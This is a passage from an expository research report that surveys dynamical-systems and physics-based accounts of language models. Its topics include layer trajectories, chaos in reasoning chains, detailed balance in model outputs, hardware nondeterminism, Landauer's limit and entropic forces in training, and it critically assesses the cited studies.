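We can also try to explain a trained network's answer by following its activations from the prompt to the reply. Several teams have done this with language models since 2024, using measures that physicists and neuroscientists developed for gases, chaotic systems and brains.

### Two kinds of time

A language model has no clock, so researchers have to choose what to treat as time. One choice is depth. Each layer of a transformer adds an update to the activations it receives instead of replacing them. For the last token of a prompt, the rule is

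h⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = h⁽ˡ⁾ + F⁽ˡ⁾(h⁽ˡ⁾, c⁽ˡ⁾)

Here h⁽ˡ⁾ is the list of activations for that token as it enters layer l, c⁽ˡ⁾ stands for the activations of the earlier tokens, and F⁽ˡ⁾ is what that layer's attention and MLP compute. Researchers call the running total h the residual stream.

The other choice is generation. The model chooses a token, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text:

s⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = s⁽ᵗ⁾ followed by G(s⁽ᵗ⁾)

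Here s⁽ᵗ⁾ is the text after t steps, and G is the whole network plus the rule for choosing a token. With greedy decoding, the model always takes the most probable token, so the prompt determines the entire reply. With sampling, it picks a token at random according to the probabilities, and a higher "temperature" makes unlikely tokens more probable.

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, distinguish a network's vertical trajectory through its layers from its horizontal trajectory through the tokens it generates. They point out that the rule changes at each step through the layers, because every layer has its own weights, whereas every step of generation uses the same network. The vertical trajectory also ends after a few dozen layers, while generation can continue for thousands of tokens.

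### Attractors, stability and path dependence

A single number is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Suppose each step changes x according to

x ← 1.5x − 0.5x³

| Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 1.30 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.20 | −0.30 | −0.43 | −0.61 | −0.80 | −0.94 | −1.00 |

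Each row is a trajectory, the sequence of states that the system passes through. The values 1 and −1 are attractors, which means that nearby trajectories approach them. They are also stable, which means that the system returns to them after a small push. If x is exactly 0, it also stays there, but 0 is unstable because any small displacement grows by about half at each step.

Path dependence means that a system's history affects where it ends up, even under the same present conditions. Suppose x starts at 0, and we add 0.2 at the first step and subtract 0.2 at the second. It moves to 0.2, then to 0.096, and eventually to 1. If we subtract first and add second, x ends at −1.

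To find out whether a network has an attractor, researchers have to disturb its state and see whether it returns. Many trajectories can pass through the same place without returning to it after a disturbance.

### Paths through the layers

*Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B twice in each of its 32 layers, for the last token of each of 1,000 short texts. This gave 64 readings per text, each of 4,096 numbers, which the paper calls units. Each unit's activation correlated strongly with its activation at the next reading, typically with a coefficient above 0.8 even in the earliest layers.

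The architecture makes much of this continuity likely, although they found it surprising. Each layer adds to the previous state, so neighbouring readings share most of their content. Even if every update were random noise with half the variance of the state it was added to, the correlation between neighbouring states would be 1/√1.5, or about 0.82.

The steps between readings also grew longer, most steeply in the last third of the network. *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (2024) reports that the spacing between layers grows exponentially in most trained models but is uniform in untrained ones. The acceleration therefore develops during training, although this does not explain its function. Trained models also have straighter paths, with an average score of 4.25 compared with 6.54 before training (lower is straighter).

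Fernando and Guitchounts also plotted each unit's activation against its rate of change. A swinging pendulum traces loops in such a plot. The units' paths made 10.74 rotations on average, compared with about zero when the researchers shuffled the order of the layers. But shuffling also destroys the continuity that comes from adding updates to a running total, so an untrained network would have been a fairer comparison.

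Their most direct test for an attractor was to "teleport" the residual stream. They found the two directions in which the activations varied most, replaced the activations at a chosen layer with various points in that plane, and tracked the next 12 readings. After a disturbance at layer 7, 15 or 23, the paths tended to head back towards the undisturbed path, but after one at the first or last layer, they often ended up far from it. These results fit attractor-like behaviour in the middle layers better than in the "lower layers", where the paper's summary places it.

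Fernando and Guitchounts did not test whether the model still produced the same next word. A path can return to its usual region of a two-dimensional plot while the model's answer changes, because the plot omits thousands of other dimensions. Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside a model changes its answer, but there is no reason to expect the swap to show up in the two directions along which the model's activations vary most.

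### The average path and the individual answer

*Lines of Thought in Large Language Models* (Sarfati, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a more complete equation for movement through the layers. The researchers cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of 50-token pieces and followed the last token of each piece through GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and 1,024 dimensions. The paths formed a bundle. When the researchers kept only the 256 most important directions after each layer, the model's output probabilities stayed close to the original ones, with a difference about 10% as large as the usual difference between outputs for unrelated texts.

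This tests behaviour because it compares the model's next-token predictions. But 256 directions are still a quarter of the total, and they rotate from layer to layer, so no single set works throughout the network.

The team then approximated the movement from layer t to layer t + τ by

x(t + τ) = R(t + τ) Λ(t, τ) R(t)ᵀ x(t) + w(t, τ)

In the first term, read from right to left, R(t)ᵀ expresses the position x(t) in terms of the bundle's main directions at layer t. Λ stretches each coordinate by the same factor as the whole bundle stretches in that direction, and R(t + τ) rotates the result to match the bundle's new orientation. If a token is 3 units along the first direction and 1 along the second, and the bundle stretches by factors of 1.2 and 1.5, the equation places the token 3.6 units along the new first direction and 1.5 along the new second one, plus an error w.

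The errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero. In GPT-2, their variance is roughly 0.64e^(0.18(t + τ)), which gives about 5.5 at layer 12 and 48 at layer 24. A linear classifier could hardly distinguish the predicted positions from the real ones, with 46% to 61% accuracy compared with 50% for guessing. The pattern also held in Llama 2, Mistral and two small Llama 3.2 models, though most of them departed from it at the last layer.

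The controls are better than in most work of this kind. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the paths were nearly straight and parallel, and the equation failed. Randomising only the second half of the network made the paths stop advancing at layer 12 and spread out around that point. Random tokens followed a path similar to that of real text, but a linear classifier could separate the two at every layer.

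The equation describes the bundle well, but it is seriously limited as a description of individual texts. The network is deterministic, and w appears random only because the equation leaves out most of what distinguishes one text from another. Prompts about the capitals of France and Japan could share nearly the same average movement, and the difference between "Paris" and "Tokyo" would then lie mostly in w. Sarfati and colleagues similarly suggest that the true "meaning" of the activations lies in individual variability. They imagine future systems in which a few equations handle the shared movement and a smaller neural network handles the part that carries meaning.

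### Shapes and clusters during generation

Studies of generation also often find that paths occupy few dimensions. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) reports that the activations of several current models collapse onto low-dimensional surfaces as the models reason, even though no bottleneck in the architecture forces them to. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) follows models sentence by sentence and finds that 40 directions capture about half the variation in their paths. It presents these directions as a practical approximation, which is sensible because the other half of the variation could easily contain what distinguishes a right answer from a wrong one.

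*Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the regions where paths end up "semantic attractors". It used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, to continue a prompt 400 times under 40 different sampling settings. The activations usually formed four clusters. Because the clusters appeared under so many settings, they are unlikely to be an accident of one temperature. But clusters only show where paths gather. Calling them attractors also requires evidence that the activations return to them after a disturbance, and calling them "semantic" requires evidence about what the texts in each cluster have in common.

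### Chaos in chains of thought

A chaotic system is deterministic, but tiny differences in its starting state grow until prediction becomes impossible. If two trajectories begin a distance d₀ apart, their distance at first grows roughly as

d(t) ≈ d₀e^(λt)

where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. A positive exponent means that the trajectories separate. In the example with x, the exponent near 0 is ln 1.5, or about 0.41, but the system is not chaotic, because every trajectory soon settles. In a chaotic system, the separation continues while the trajectories stay within a limited region and never repeat.

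Jaca and colleagues looked for this behaviour in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which writes out a chain of thought before answering. They used greedy decoding, made tiny random changes to the numbers that encode the prompt, and compared the replies. In about 90% of pairs, the two runs at first produced identical tokens, and the distance between their activations sometimes shrank. At some point the runs produced different tokens, and the distance jumped.

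For example, two candidate tokens might have scores of 4.001 and 4.000. A disturbance that raises the second score by 0.0005 has no effect on the text, but one that raises it by 0.002 changes the token, and the copies process different texts from then on. Any program that picks the top-scoring option and feeds it back to itself is this sensitive to small disturbances when two options are nearly tied.

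The data mostly lacked the smooth exponential growth of textbook chaos, and exponential curves fitted them poorly, so the team relied more on the number of tokens before the first difference. A greedy model with a limited context window cannot strictly be chaotic, because it has finitely many possible states and must eventually repeat one. But that could take a very long time, so the experiment is still good evidence of extreme sensitivity.

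The researchers also limited how many previous tokens the attention layers could use. With a window of one token, the copies never diverged. With very small windows, they diverged almost immediately. With somewhat larger windows, they often never diverged, because the disturbed prompt left the window before it could change a token. With the largest windows, they diverged again, but later. These results confirm that attention carries the disturbance forward, although nothing else in a transformer could carry it from the activations at one position to those at the next.

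None of these measures shows whether the final answer changes, because two solutions to an arithmetic problem can differ from the third word onwards and still reach the same total. Jaca and colleagues interpret the jumps as crossings between "semantic basins", regions of similar meaning, but one cannot tell from the distances alone what the regions mean. When they found grid-like patterns in plots of how often a path returned near its earlier positions, they had to read the model's replies to learn that the patterns came from numbered lists and repeated templates.

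### Regimes of activity in GPT-2

*Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (Ugail and Howard, January 2026) applies two measures from brain research to GPT-2 medium. The first, the Hurst exponent, measures how long fluctuations persist. It is 0.5 when a rise doesn't help predict what follows, and higher when rises tend to follow rises. The second, metastability, measures how much the synchrony between activations varies over time.

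The researchers recorded 128 activations while the model generated 256 tokens, repeating this 15 times in each of five conditions. They treated a Hurst exponent of 0.7 as ideal because it is typical of recordings from people who are awake. They combined the two measures into one score, with zero as the average over all trials.

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompts that ask for reasoning | 0.41 |
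| The same prompts, with noise added to some weights | 0.19 |
| The same prompts, with some attention heads removed | 0.17 |
| The same prompts, with very random sampling | −0.19 |
| Prompts that ask for a repeated word or phrase | −0.58 |

After correcting for multiple comparisons, they report that reasoning differed significantly only from random sampling. The published statistics are hard to reconcile, however. For reasoning against repetition, the averages and standard errors imply a t-value, the difference divided by its standard error, of

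(0.411 + 0.575)/√(0.077² + 0.098²) ≈ 7.9

but the paper gives 2.48. We should therefore be cautious about its claims of significance in either direction.

A simpler explanation for the differences in score is also possible, which is that the models were reading different text. A model that keeps writing "hello" keeps reading "hello", so its activations will follow a different rhythm from those of a model that writes an argument. The damage was in layers 20 to 23, but the recordings came from blocks 1, 4, 7 and 10. Activations flow only forwards through the layers, so the damage could affect the recordings only by changing the text that the model wrote and then read. When the researchers used only the two earliest blocks, the model with missing heads scored 0.44 and the intact one 0.20.

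Ugail and Howard acknowledge that they did not control for how repetitive the text was or link the score to performance. "Structured reasoning" refers to the type of prompt, so the name is not evidence that a model as weak as GPT-2 reasoned well in response.

### Detailed balance between replies

We can also ignore the activations and treat each complete reply as one state. In *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave models a word whose letters add up to 100, such as "attitude", counting A as 1 and Z as 26, and asked for another. In some experiments they used the model's answer as the next prompt, and in others they counted how often each word led to each of the others.

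They wanted to know whether these transitions obey detailed balance, a condition that physical systems meet at equilibrium:

π(f)P(g|f) = π(g)P(f|g)

Here π(f) is how often the system is in state f in the long run, and P(g|f) is the probability of moving from f to g. The condition says that movement from f to g is exactly as common as movement back. If it holds, we can give every state a height, or potential, V, such that

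ln[P(g|f)/P(f|g)] = V(f) − V(g)

For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved from "personal" to "attitude" in all 3,500 recorded cases, but from "attitude" to "personal" in only 31 of 3,542. The natural logarithm of the ratio of these two rates is about 4.7, so "personal" lies 4.7 units above "attitude".

Two states can always be given heights in this way, so a test needs a loop. Suppose a model moved from A to B, from B to C and from C to A three times as often as in the opposite directions. Each step would have to go down by ln 3, or about 1.1, so we would arrive back at A 3.3 units below where we started, which is impossible because A can have only one height.

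Claude produced only five valid words in 20,000 attempts, so its data contained no loop with transitions in both directions. The informative tests come from GPT-5 Nano, which produced 645 words, and from a system of several models that proposed 7,484 formulas to fit a set of measurements. In both, the sums around loops of three states were close to zero, within the measurement error.

The researchers also fitted the heights to the observed transitions and measured the match by correlation, where 1 is a perfect match. Fitting produces some correlation by itself, so they repeated the procedure on scrambled transitions and on simulated ones that obeyed detailed balance exactly.

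| System | Correlation | Scrambled transitions | Simulated balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several models, proposing formulas | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5 Nano, words that add up to 100 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, five-letter words starting with S | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 models, random numbers | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 Nano, random numbers | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.86 |

These controls make it unlikely that the fitting alone produced the result. The evidence is strong for the formulas and weaker for the words beginning with S, whose results are not far above those for the random numbers.

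The heights also predict behaviour to some extent. The team searched for an expression to calculate a formula's height from features such as its complexity and whether its syntax was valid. About 70% of the more common transitions lowered the calculated height, and 26% raised it.

"Attitude" is also an example of an attractor. The researchers started 100 chains from different words and strings, including "ZZXX", and ran each for ten steps. With Claude, 89 chains reached "attitude", and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 99 did. Gemini then tended to alternate between "attitude" and "discipline", since the task required a different word at each step. The two models' landscapes differed, however, with "discipline" only 0.6 units above "attitude" for Gemini but 6.4 above it for Claude.

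Song and colleagues suggest that models may therefore generate text by implicitly learning a potential instead of rules and strategies, but this does not follow from detailed balance, because a system can follow rules and have a potential at the same time. For example, the Metropolis algorithm, which physicists have used since 1953 to simulate matter, consists of a few explicit rules chosen so that it would obey detailed balance.

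The equation for detailed balance contains only probabilities, but this study relies on meaning both to define the states and to explain when the equation applies. It treats many different sequences of tokens as one state because they all give the same word or formula. It explains the poor results with random numbers by saying that detailed balance need not hold when the states have no meaning that the model can understand.

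### Is a mode harder to leave than to enter?

Suppose a chatbot has started to apologise or to refuse requests. We might want to know whether it takes more effort to stop this behaviour than it took to start it. Kelly (2026), in *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models*, argues that researchers cannot even pose this question in the vocabulary of circuits:

1. A mode that is harder to leave than to enter has a transition cost that depends on direction.
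2. To describe such a cost, we have to treat the model as having a state that persists and can resist change.
3. A circuit is a fixed structure, and we describe it by how it turns inputs into outputs, without reference to the history of a reply.
4. Therefore, the question needs another level of explanation, which treats generation as a trajectory.

Kelly makes the same complaint about two other descriptions. If we describe a model only as a function that gives next-token probabilities, each step is a new use of that function. If we describe it by its beliefs and intentions, we can say that it remains apologetic but not how much it would take to change that.

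To measure the cost, Kelly proposes the asymmetry coefficient

A = R_out/R_in

R_in is the smallest vector researchers must add to the activations to move the model into a mode, and R_out is the smallest that moves it out again. They would use a probe to decide when the model has crossed the boundary.

We can calculate a similar ratio for the example with x by adding a constant 0.1 to its rule. The two attractors move to about 1.09 and −0.88. A steady push of just over 0.09 moves x from the lower attractor to the upper one, but moving it back takes a push of just over 0.29 in the other direction. A is therefore about 3.2 for the upper attractor.

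A coefficient above 1 would not by itself show that a language model has attractors. Kelly distinguishes four explanations by the pattern of results each predicts.

| Why a mode might persist | Is it harder to leave than to enter? | How it ends as steering increases |
|---|---|---|
| The current text makes similar text more likely | No | Gradually |
| Training rewarded entering the mode more than leaving it | Only for modes that training favoured, such as refusal | Gradually |
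| The model's own words keep reinforcing the mode | Yes | Gradually |
| The mode is an attractor | Yes, including for neutral modes such as wordiness | It persists, then ends abruptly |

Nobody has yet reported these measurements. The existing evidence Kelly collects includes work by McKenzie and colleagues, who pushed models off topic by steering their activations and found that large models sometimes returned to the task while the steering continued. Kelly accepts that an attractor could explain this, but so could the influence of the original prompt.

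The example with x raises a problem for the proposed test. Leaving the upper attractor is the same event as entering the lower one, so if A is 3.2 for one attractor, it must be about 0.3 for the other. Similarly, if a model can only be wordy or terse, wordiness and terseness cannot both be harder to leave than to enter. Researchers would need to say in advance which of two opposite modes should have the higher coefficient. Entering a mode can also be as abrupt as leaving one, whereas Kelly expects gradual entry.

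Kelly considers path dependence the best single test. Researchers would bring a model to the same state by two different routes and check whether one route makes the state harder to leave. But a transformer given exactly the same text computes the same activations, regardless of how the text was produced. The route could matter if earlier steering had changed the activations that the model stores and reuses. If the two texts were only similar, an apparent effect of the route might come from the difference in wording.

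Premise 3 is also too strong. An engineer can explain from its wiring why a thermostat turns the heating on at 19 degrees but does not turn it off until 21. A language model also has feedback, because it reads its own output. Researchers could describe a circuit that detects apologies in the earlier text and makes another apology more likely, and calculate how much steering would overcome it. McKenzie and colleagues traced part of the resistance they found to particular internal features by removing those features and observing the effect.

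Kelly is right that a circuit diagram for a single token leaves this question out, and that researchers who study circuits have had little reason to ask it. But the proposed measurement depends on the older methods, because researchers have to train a probe on examples labelled as refusals before they can measure how hard it is to leave a refusal.

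## Whether the dynamics of a neural network are physical

Explanations by dynamics borrow many terms from physics, but the terms can have quite different meanings there. A chip in a data centre might run at 60 °C while the language model on it generates text at a temperature of 0.7. Cooling the chip doesn't change the model's temperature setting, which only controls how often the model picks unlikely tokens.

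### Three kinds of quantity

We can sort the quantities by what someone would have to change in order to change them.

| Kind of quantity | Examples | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Energy, heat, voltage | The chips, their power supply and their cooling |
| Computation | Loss, gradients, activations | The weights, the data and the update rule |
| Named by analogy with physics | Temperature of training noise, entropic force | Mostly the learning rate, the batch size and the data |

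Most of the confusion comes from quantities named by analogy with things a physicist could measure. Researchers calculate these quantities from gradients and other numbers in the program, so they are properties of the computation.

### The same training run on different machines

Suppose we train the one-node network from the beginning of this report, which is small enough to work through by hand, on two brands of chip and then with pencil and paper. Each run starts from the same weights, uses the same examples in the same order, and rounds every number in the same way. The loss then falls by exactly the same steps in all three runs, even though the physical processes differ. We couldn't tell from the loss curve which machine produced it, or from the electricity used what the network had learned. Hardware quantities explain what resources a run used, while the loss, gradients and activations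 explain how the network came to behave as it does. This fits Marr's view that different machinery can carry out the same procedure.

Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, did most of this experiment with a real language model. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 200 steps on AMD chips and again on NVIDIA chips, using a method that makes the important sums exact. The losses and final weights matched to the last bit. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a smaller model so that anyone can replay a single step on an NVIDIA chip, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor and get exactly the published result. A person could in principle do the training with pencil and paper. The model has about 1.1 billion weights outside its token embeddings and was trained on 400 billion tokens, so at six operations per weight per token and one operation a second, the job would take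 about 80 trillion years.

Energy use can differ a lot even with the same type of chip. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) includes measurements of a fine-tuning task that always stopped at the same loss. One server finished in half an hour and used 3.39 kilowatt-hours, while eight servers finished in about five minutes and used 5.43.

### When the hardware changes the answer

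Exact agreement between different chips takes deliberate effort. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. If we add 0.0016 and 0.0027 first and then add 1, the total of 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078. If we start with 1 and add the small numbers one at a time, each result rounds back down to 1. Different chips split long sums in different ways, and some also round intermediate results differently.

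Small differences in arithmetic often have little effect on the outcome of training, but not always. When Rhyner and colleagues used the chip makers' standard software instead of their own, the AMD and NVIDIA losses differed from the first step. The median difference was 0.75% on web text and 1.19% on computer code, with peaks of 13% and 20%. These runs used 4-bit numbers, which make training unusually sensitive to rounding. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that the loss of the language model Ling-flash-2.0 differed between two kinds of chip by less than a thousandth on average. But *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) reports that the loss of an earlier Ling model converged quite differently after a change of platform, and that its developers had to align both the basic operations and the surrounding software.

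They can matter more when a trained model writes a long answer. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested language models under twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, always taking the most probable token. With 16-bit numbers (BF16), one small reasoning model's score on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve, or about three of the competition's 30 problems. With 32-bit numbers, the score did not vary. As in the experiments by Jaca and colleagues, the outputs diverged where two tokens were almost equally probable. For example, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another.

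*Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (Pazienza, 2026) found similar near-ties in AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. The program proposes several structures and ranks them. Moving from one generation of Google's chips to another changed the top-ranked structure in 18% of predictions. Changing the platform turned a correct answer into an incorrect one, or the reverse, in less than 4% of cases, while changing the random seed did so in about 10%.

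Hardware can affect a network's behaviour, but usually through the order in which it adds numbers and the rule it uses for rounding, rather than through its heat or voltage. A person could follow the same order and rounding rule on paper and get the same answer as the chip. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) fixed the order and arithmetic for a model's linear layers, which do most of its calculations. Three NVIDIA chip designs then gave identical results in all seven test cases, whereas with an older method none of the seven matched on all three chips. They also found differences that looked like a hardware effect but arose because one model's prompt template inserted the current date, so runs on different days received different prompts.

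Timing is a more serious exception. Some programs add partial sums in whatever order the parallel calculations finish, and others try several methods on the chip and keep the fastest. In both cases, the physical speed of the hardware helps determine a sum, and perhaps the next word. A fault that flips a bit in memory would be another exception.

### Landauer's limit

Physics also sets a minimum cost for some computations. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer considered what happens when a computer erases a bit, so that a memory cell that could have held 0 or 1 now holds 0 for certain. Two possible states have become one, which lowers the entropy of the cell. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must receive heat of at least

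k_B T ln 2

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, a warm room, this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

*Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (Tkachenko, 2025) estimates the minimum energy per token for a language model with 65 billion weights. The model carries out about two operations per weight for each token. If each operation erases 16 bits, the minimum is about 6 × 10⁻⁹ joules per token. Real hardware uses about 1 joule, more than a hundred million times as much.

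Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, is a physical quantity, but it doesn't explain what a model writes because it is the same whether the bit was part of "Paris" or "Tokyo".

### A network made of springs

The line between hardware and computation is much less clear for a machine that computes by settling into a relaxed state. Tkachenko describes such a machine, in which springs connect each layer's actual state to the state that the previous layer calls for. Its energy is

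H = (κ/2) Σₙ ‖xₙ − fₙ(Wₙxₙ₋₁ + bₙ)‖²

where xₙ is the state of layer n, Wₙ and bₙ are its weights and biases, fₙ is its non-linear function, and κ is the stiffness of the springs.

Our one-node network would need two springs. With stiffness 1 its energy is

H = ½(h − max(0, w₁x))² + ½(y − w₂h)²

At the start of training, w₁ was 0.5, w₂ was 1 and the input was 2. If we fix only the input, the machine settles at h = 1 and y = 1, the same values the digital network computes, and neither spring stretches. To train it, we also hold the output at the right answer, 3. The hidden node then settles at h = 2, halfway between 1, where the first spring would be unstretched, and 3, where the second would be. Each spring stretches by 1, so the machine stores an energy of 1. This energy is its loss, and it falls to zero only when the weights give the right answer without our holding the output there.

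The hidden node stays still because the springs pull on it equally hard in opposite directions. Because these forces balance, an error at the output also puts stress on the first weight. Tkachenko shows that in a deeper network the same balance reproduces the equations of backpropagation, the standard procedure for calculating gradients layer by layer. If the weights can move, they relax under the stress and the network learns, but it doesn't necessarily follow exactly the same path as a digital network. In our example, the hidden node has already shifted towards the answer, so the slopes for w₁ and w₂ are both −2, whereas ordinary gradient descent started with −4 and −2.

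Energy per token, as Tkachenko estimates it, differs enormously between machines of the two kinds.

| Task | Current hardware | Landauer's limit for a digital network | Springs, moving very slowly | Springs, at the fastest useful speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a model with 65 billion weights | 1 J | 10⁻⁸ J | 0 | 10⁻¹⁴ J |
| Training a model with 671 billion weights | 0.1 J | 10⁻⁸ J | 10⁻²² J | 10⁻¹⁴ J |

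The zero does not violate Landauer's limit. The springs have only one relaxed state for each input, so the machine has no stored alternative to erase, and if the input changes slowly enough, all the work put in is recovered. Learning always dissipates some energy, because the weights have to settle firmly enough for the change to stand out from their thermal jitter. *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning* (2016) had derived a related limit for model neurons with such jitter, showing that the entropy produced during learning bounds how much information they can learn.

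Temperature in the ordinary sense also affects this machine's behaviour. Tkachenko simulated a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and its accuracy fell to chance when the work done to switch between images was too small compared with the thermal noise. An explanation of why the machine misread a digit might therefore have to include its temperature.

Nobody has built the machine, however. Tkachenko tested it in a simulation on an ordinary computer, where the strain was again only a number in memory. The design leaves out attention, and the estimates omit what it would take to hold the weights in place after training. The estimates show what physics permits, but they are far from a full account of what a real device would require.

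### Entropic forces in training

*Neural Thermodynamics* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025) argues that something similar to an entropic force acts on the weights of a digital network. An entropic force comes from the number of possible arrangements, not from stored energy. For example, a stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its long molecules have many more ways to be coiled than to be straight.

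Their starting point is that training takes steps of a definite size. With the loss ½Sx², a curvature S of 1 and a learning rate η of 0.1, one update multiplies x by 0.9. Gradient flow over the same time would multiply it by e^(−0.1), or about 0.905, so the real step goes slightly further. Gradient flow would match the real step if the curvature were about 1.05. That amounts to adding (η/4)(Sx)² to the loss, and Sx is simply the slope. For a whole network, and ignoring weight decay (a common penalty on large weights), the result is

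effective loss = L + (η/4) × average of ‖g‖²

where g is the list of slopes for one random batch of examples. Training therefore favours weights for which the slopes are small in each batch, even among weights with the same loss.

In the two-weight network, suppose the target slope is 3 and the answers in the training data contain random errors with an average square of 1. If each batch is a single example, the average of ‖g‖² at a solution is w₁² + w₂². Weights of 1 and 3 give 10, while two weights of √3 (about 1.73) give 6. Both pairs fit the data equally well, but the extra term slowly pushes the weights towards being equal. This push is the entropic force, and it shrinks the difference w₁² − w₂², which gradient flow would have kept constant.

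Ziyin and colleagues prove a general version for networks whose nodes compute max(0, z). Without weight decay, every layer has the same average squared gradient at any minimum of the effective loss. They compare this to equipartition, the principle that a gas in equilibrium shares its thermal energy equally among its directions of motion, and they treat the average squared gradient as a temperature.

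They use the same theory to explain why separately trained networks often develop similar internal states. For deep linear networks, they prove that at the best minimum of the effective loss, any hidden layer of one network matches any hidden layer of another, apart from a rotation and a change of scale. This holds even if the networks received differently transformed versions of the same data. The proof does not cover non-linear networks, and the match is no longer guaranteed when weight decay replaces the entropic term. Large image models show some alignment between layers, but it is not perfect.

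One of their experiments supports the theory more directly. When they lowered the learning rate partway through training an image classifier, its gradients grew, as we would expect if the higher learning rate had been keeping them small.

The thermodynamics is much less literal than the mathematics. The "temperature" is unrelated to the chip's physical temperature, and doubling the learning rate could double the entropic force without warming the chip. Part of the extra term remains even if every update uses all the data and nothing is random. The entropy term also has an unusual sign. A physical system at a fixed temperature tends to lower its energy minus temperature times entropy, which favors higher entropy. Here the "entropy" is added to the loss, so training tends to reduce it.

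The paper mostly uses careful wording, such as "resemble" and "akin to". A summary of the work by Ziyin and colleagues on the website of IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, goes further and says that the connection to thermodynamics "isn't metaphorical" because the mathematical structures are "genuinely analogous". Analogous structures are a good reason to try the tools of statistical physics on neural networks, but they do not make a squared gradient a form of heat.

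### Greenspan's "Is AI Physical?"

If "physical" only means obeying the laws of physics, every computer is physical. *Is AI Physical?* (Greenspan, 2025) considers this meaning but focuses more on whether physics can supply good standards for a science of AI. It discusses three standards: a theory should identify causes, apply to systems that look different, and agree with established theories where they overlap. For example, general relativity gives nearly the same results as Newton's theory when gravity is weak.

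The theory of entropic forces does fairly well by these standards. It identifies the learning rate as a cause that researchers can manipulate. It applies to many architectures, though its strongest result covers only linear ones. As the learning rate approaches zero, the extra term vanishes and leaves ordinary gradient flow. Meeting these standards shows that a theory is good, but a good theory of epidemics could meet them too, so they don't establish that a theory's subject is physical in any special sense.

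Greenspan sees deep historical links between physics and AI. John Hopfield's network stores memories as states of low energy, an idea from statistical mechanics, and Geoffrey Hinton's Boltzmann machine added randomness to it. The two shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. But Greenspan warns against expecting too much from physics. Physicists tend to prefer simple assumptions, such as treating every distribution as a bell curve, and these may fail for models trained on messy web data. Their methods may also turn out to work only in isolated cases, or to be computer science under another name. Greenspan recommends using physics without making it the only test of good AI research.

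### What "grounded in physical dynamics" can mean

A neural network on ordinary chips has physical dynamics in one sense: electric charges move when it runs. This is equally true of a spreadsheet and of the symbolic programs that Newell and Simon wrote, so it is not a reason to favour a dynamical explanation over one that uses symbols or representations.

Calling the dynamics physical could also mean that equations like those of physics describe how the network's weights or activations change. This claim is more useful, and researchers can test it by checking the equations' predictions, as they did for the edge of stability. The equations would hold just as well if a person computed the network with pencil and paper, so their success does not depend on the chip's physical properties.

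Someone who calls the dynamics physical might instead mean that energy and temperature themselves determine what the network does. That would be true of Tkachenko's springs. In a digital network, they have only minor effects, through faults and chance variations in timing, which engineers work hard to prevent.

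## Whether dynamics can replace representation-level explanation

For a digital network, the dynamics that matter are those of its weights and activations. We can set out the case for explaining networks by these dynamics as four premises:

1. We know the equations that govern training, and we can measure every quantity in them.
2. The same regularities recur across networks with different architectures, data and tasks.
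3. Training produced every structure inside a trained network, so we cannot understand these structures without knowing how they arose.
4. Equations of this kind do not presuppose human concepts, whereas someone has to decide that a feature stands for Texas.

The weaker claim is that dynamics can supply what representation-level explanations lack, for example by explaining why a network has the features it has. The claim that dynamics can replace those explanations is much stronger, because it implies that someone who had the equations and trajectories would lose nothing by ignoring what the network's states stand for.

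### Known equations and shared regularities

We know the equations of training, but knowing a system's equations is not the same as understanding it. In *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, Ganguli (2026) adopts Richard Feynman's standard that we understand a physical system if we can say something about the solutions of its equations without solving them. If we could predict how water flows only by having a computer solve the equations, we would hardly claim to understand it. Ganguli therefore wants a hierarchy of approximations for neural networks, each giving up some accuracy for simplicity.

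One of Ganguli's examples explains why training rarely gets stuck. A ball rolling down a hilly landscape can come to rest in a high valley because it has few directions in which to escape. A network can move in billions of directions, and it gets stuck only where the loss rises in all of them. If just 100 directions were each equally likely to lead up or down, the chance that all of them led up would be about 1 in 10³⁰. Because this explanation applies equally well to a network that labels cats and one that writes poetry, it cannot explain what either has learned.

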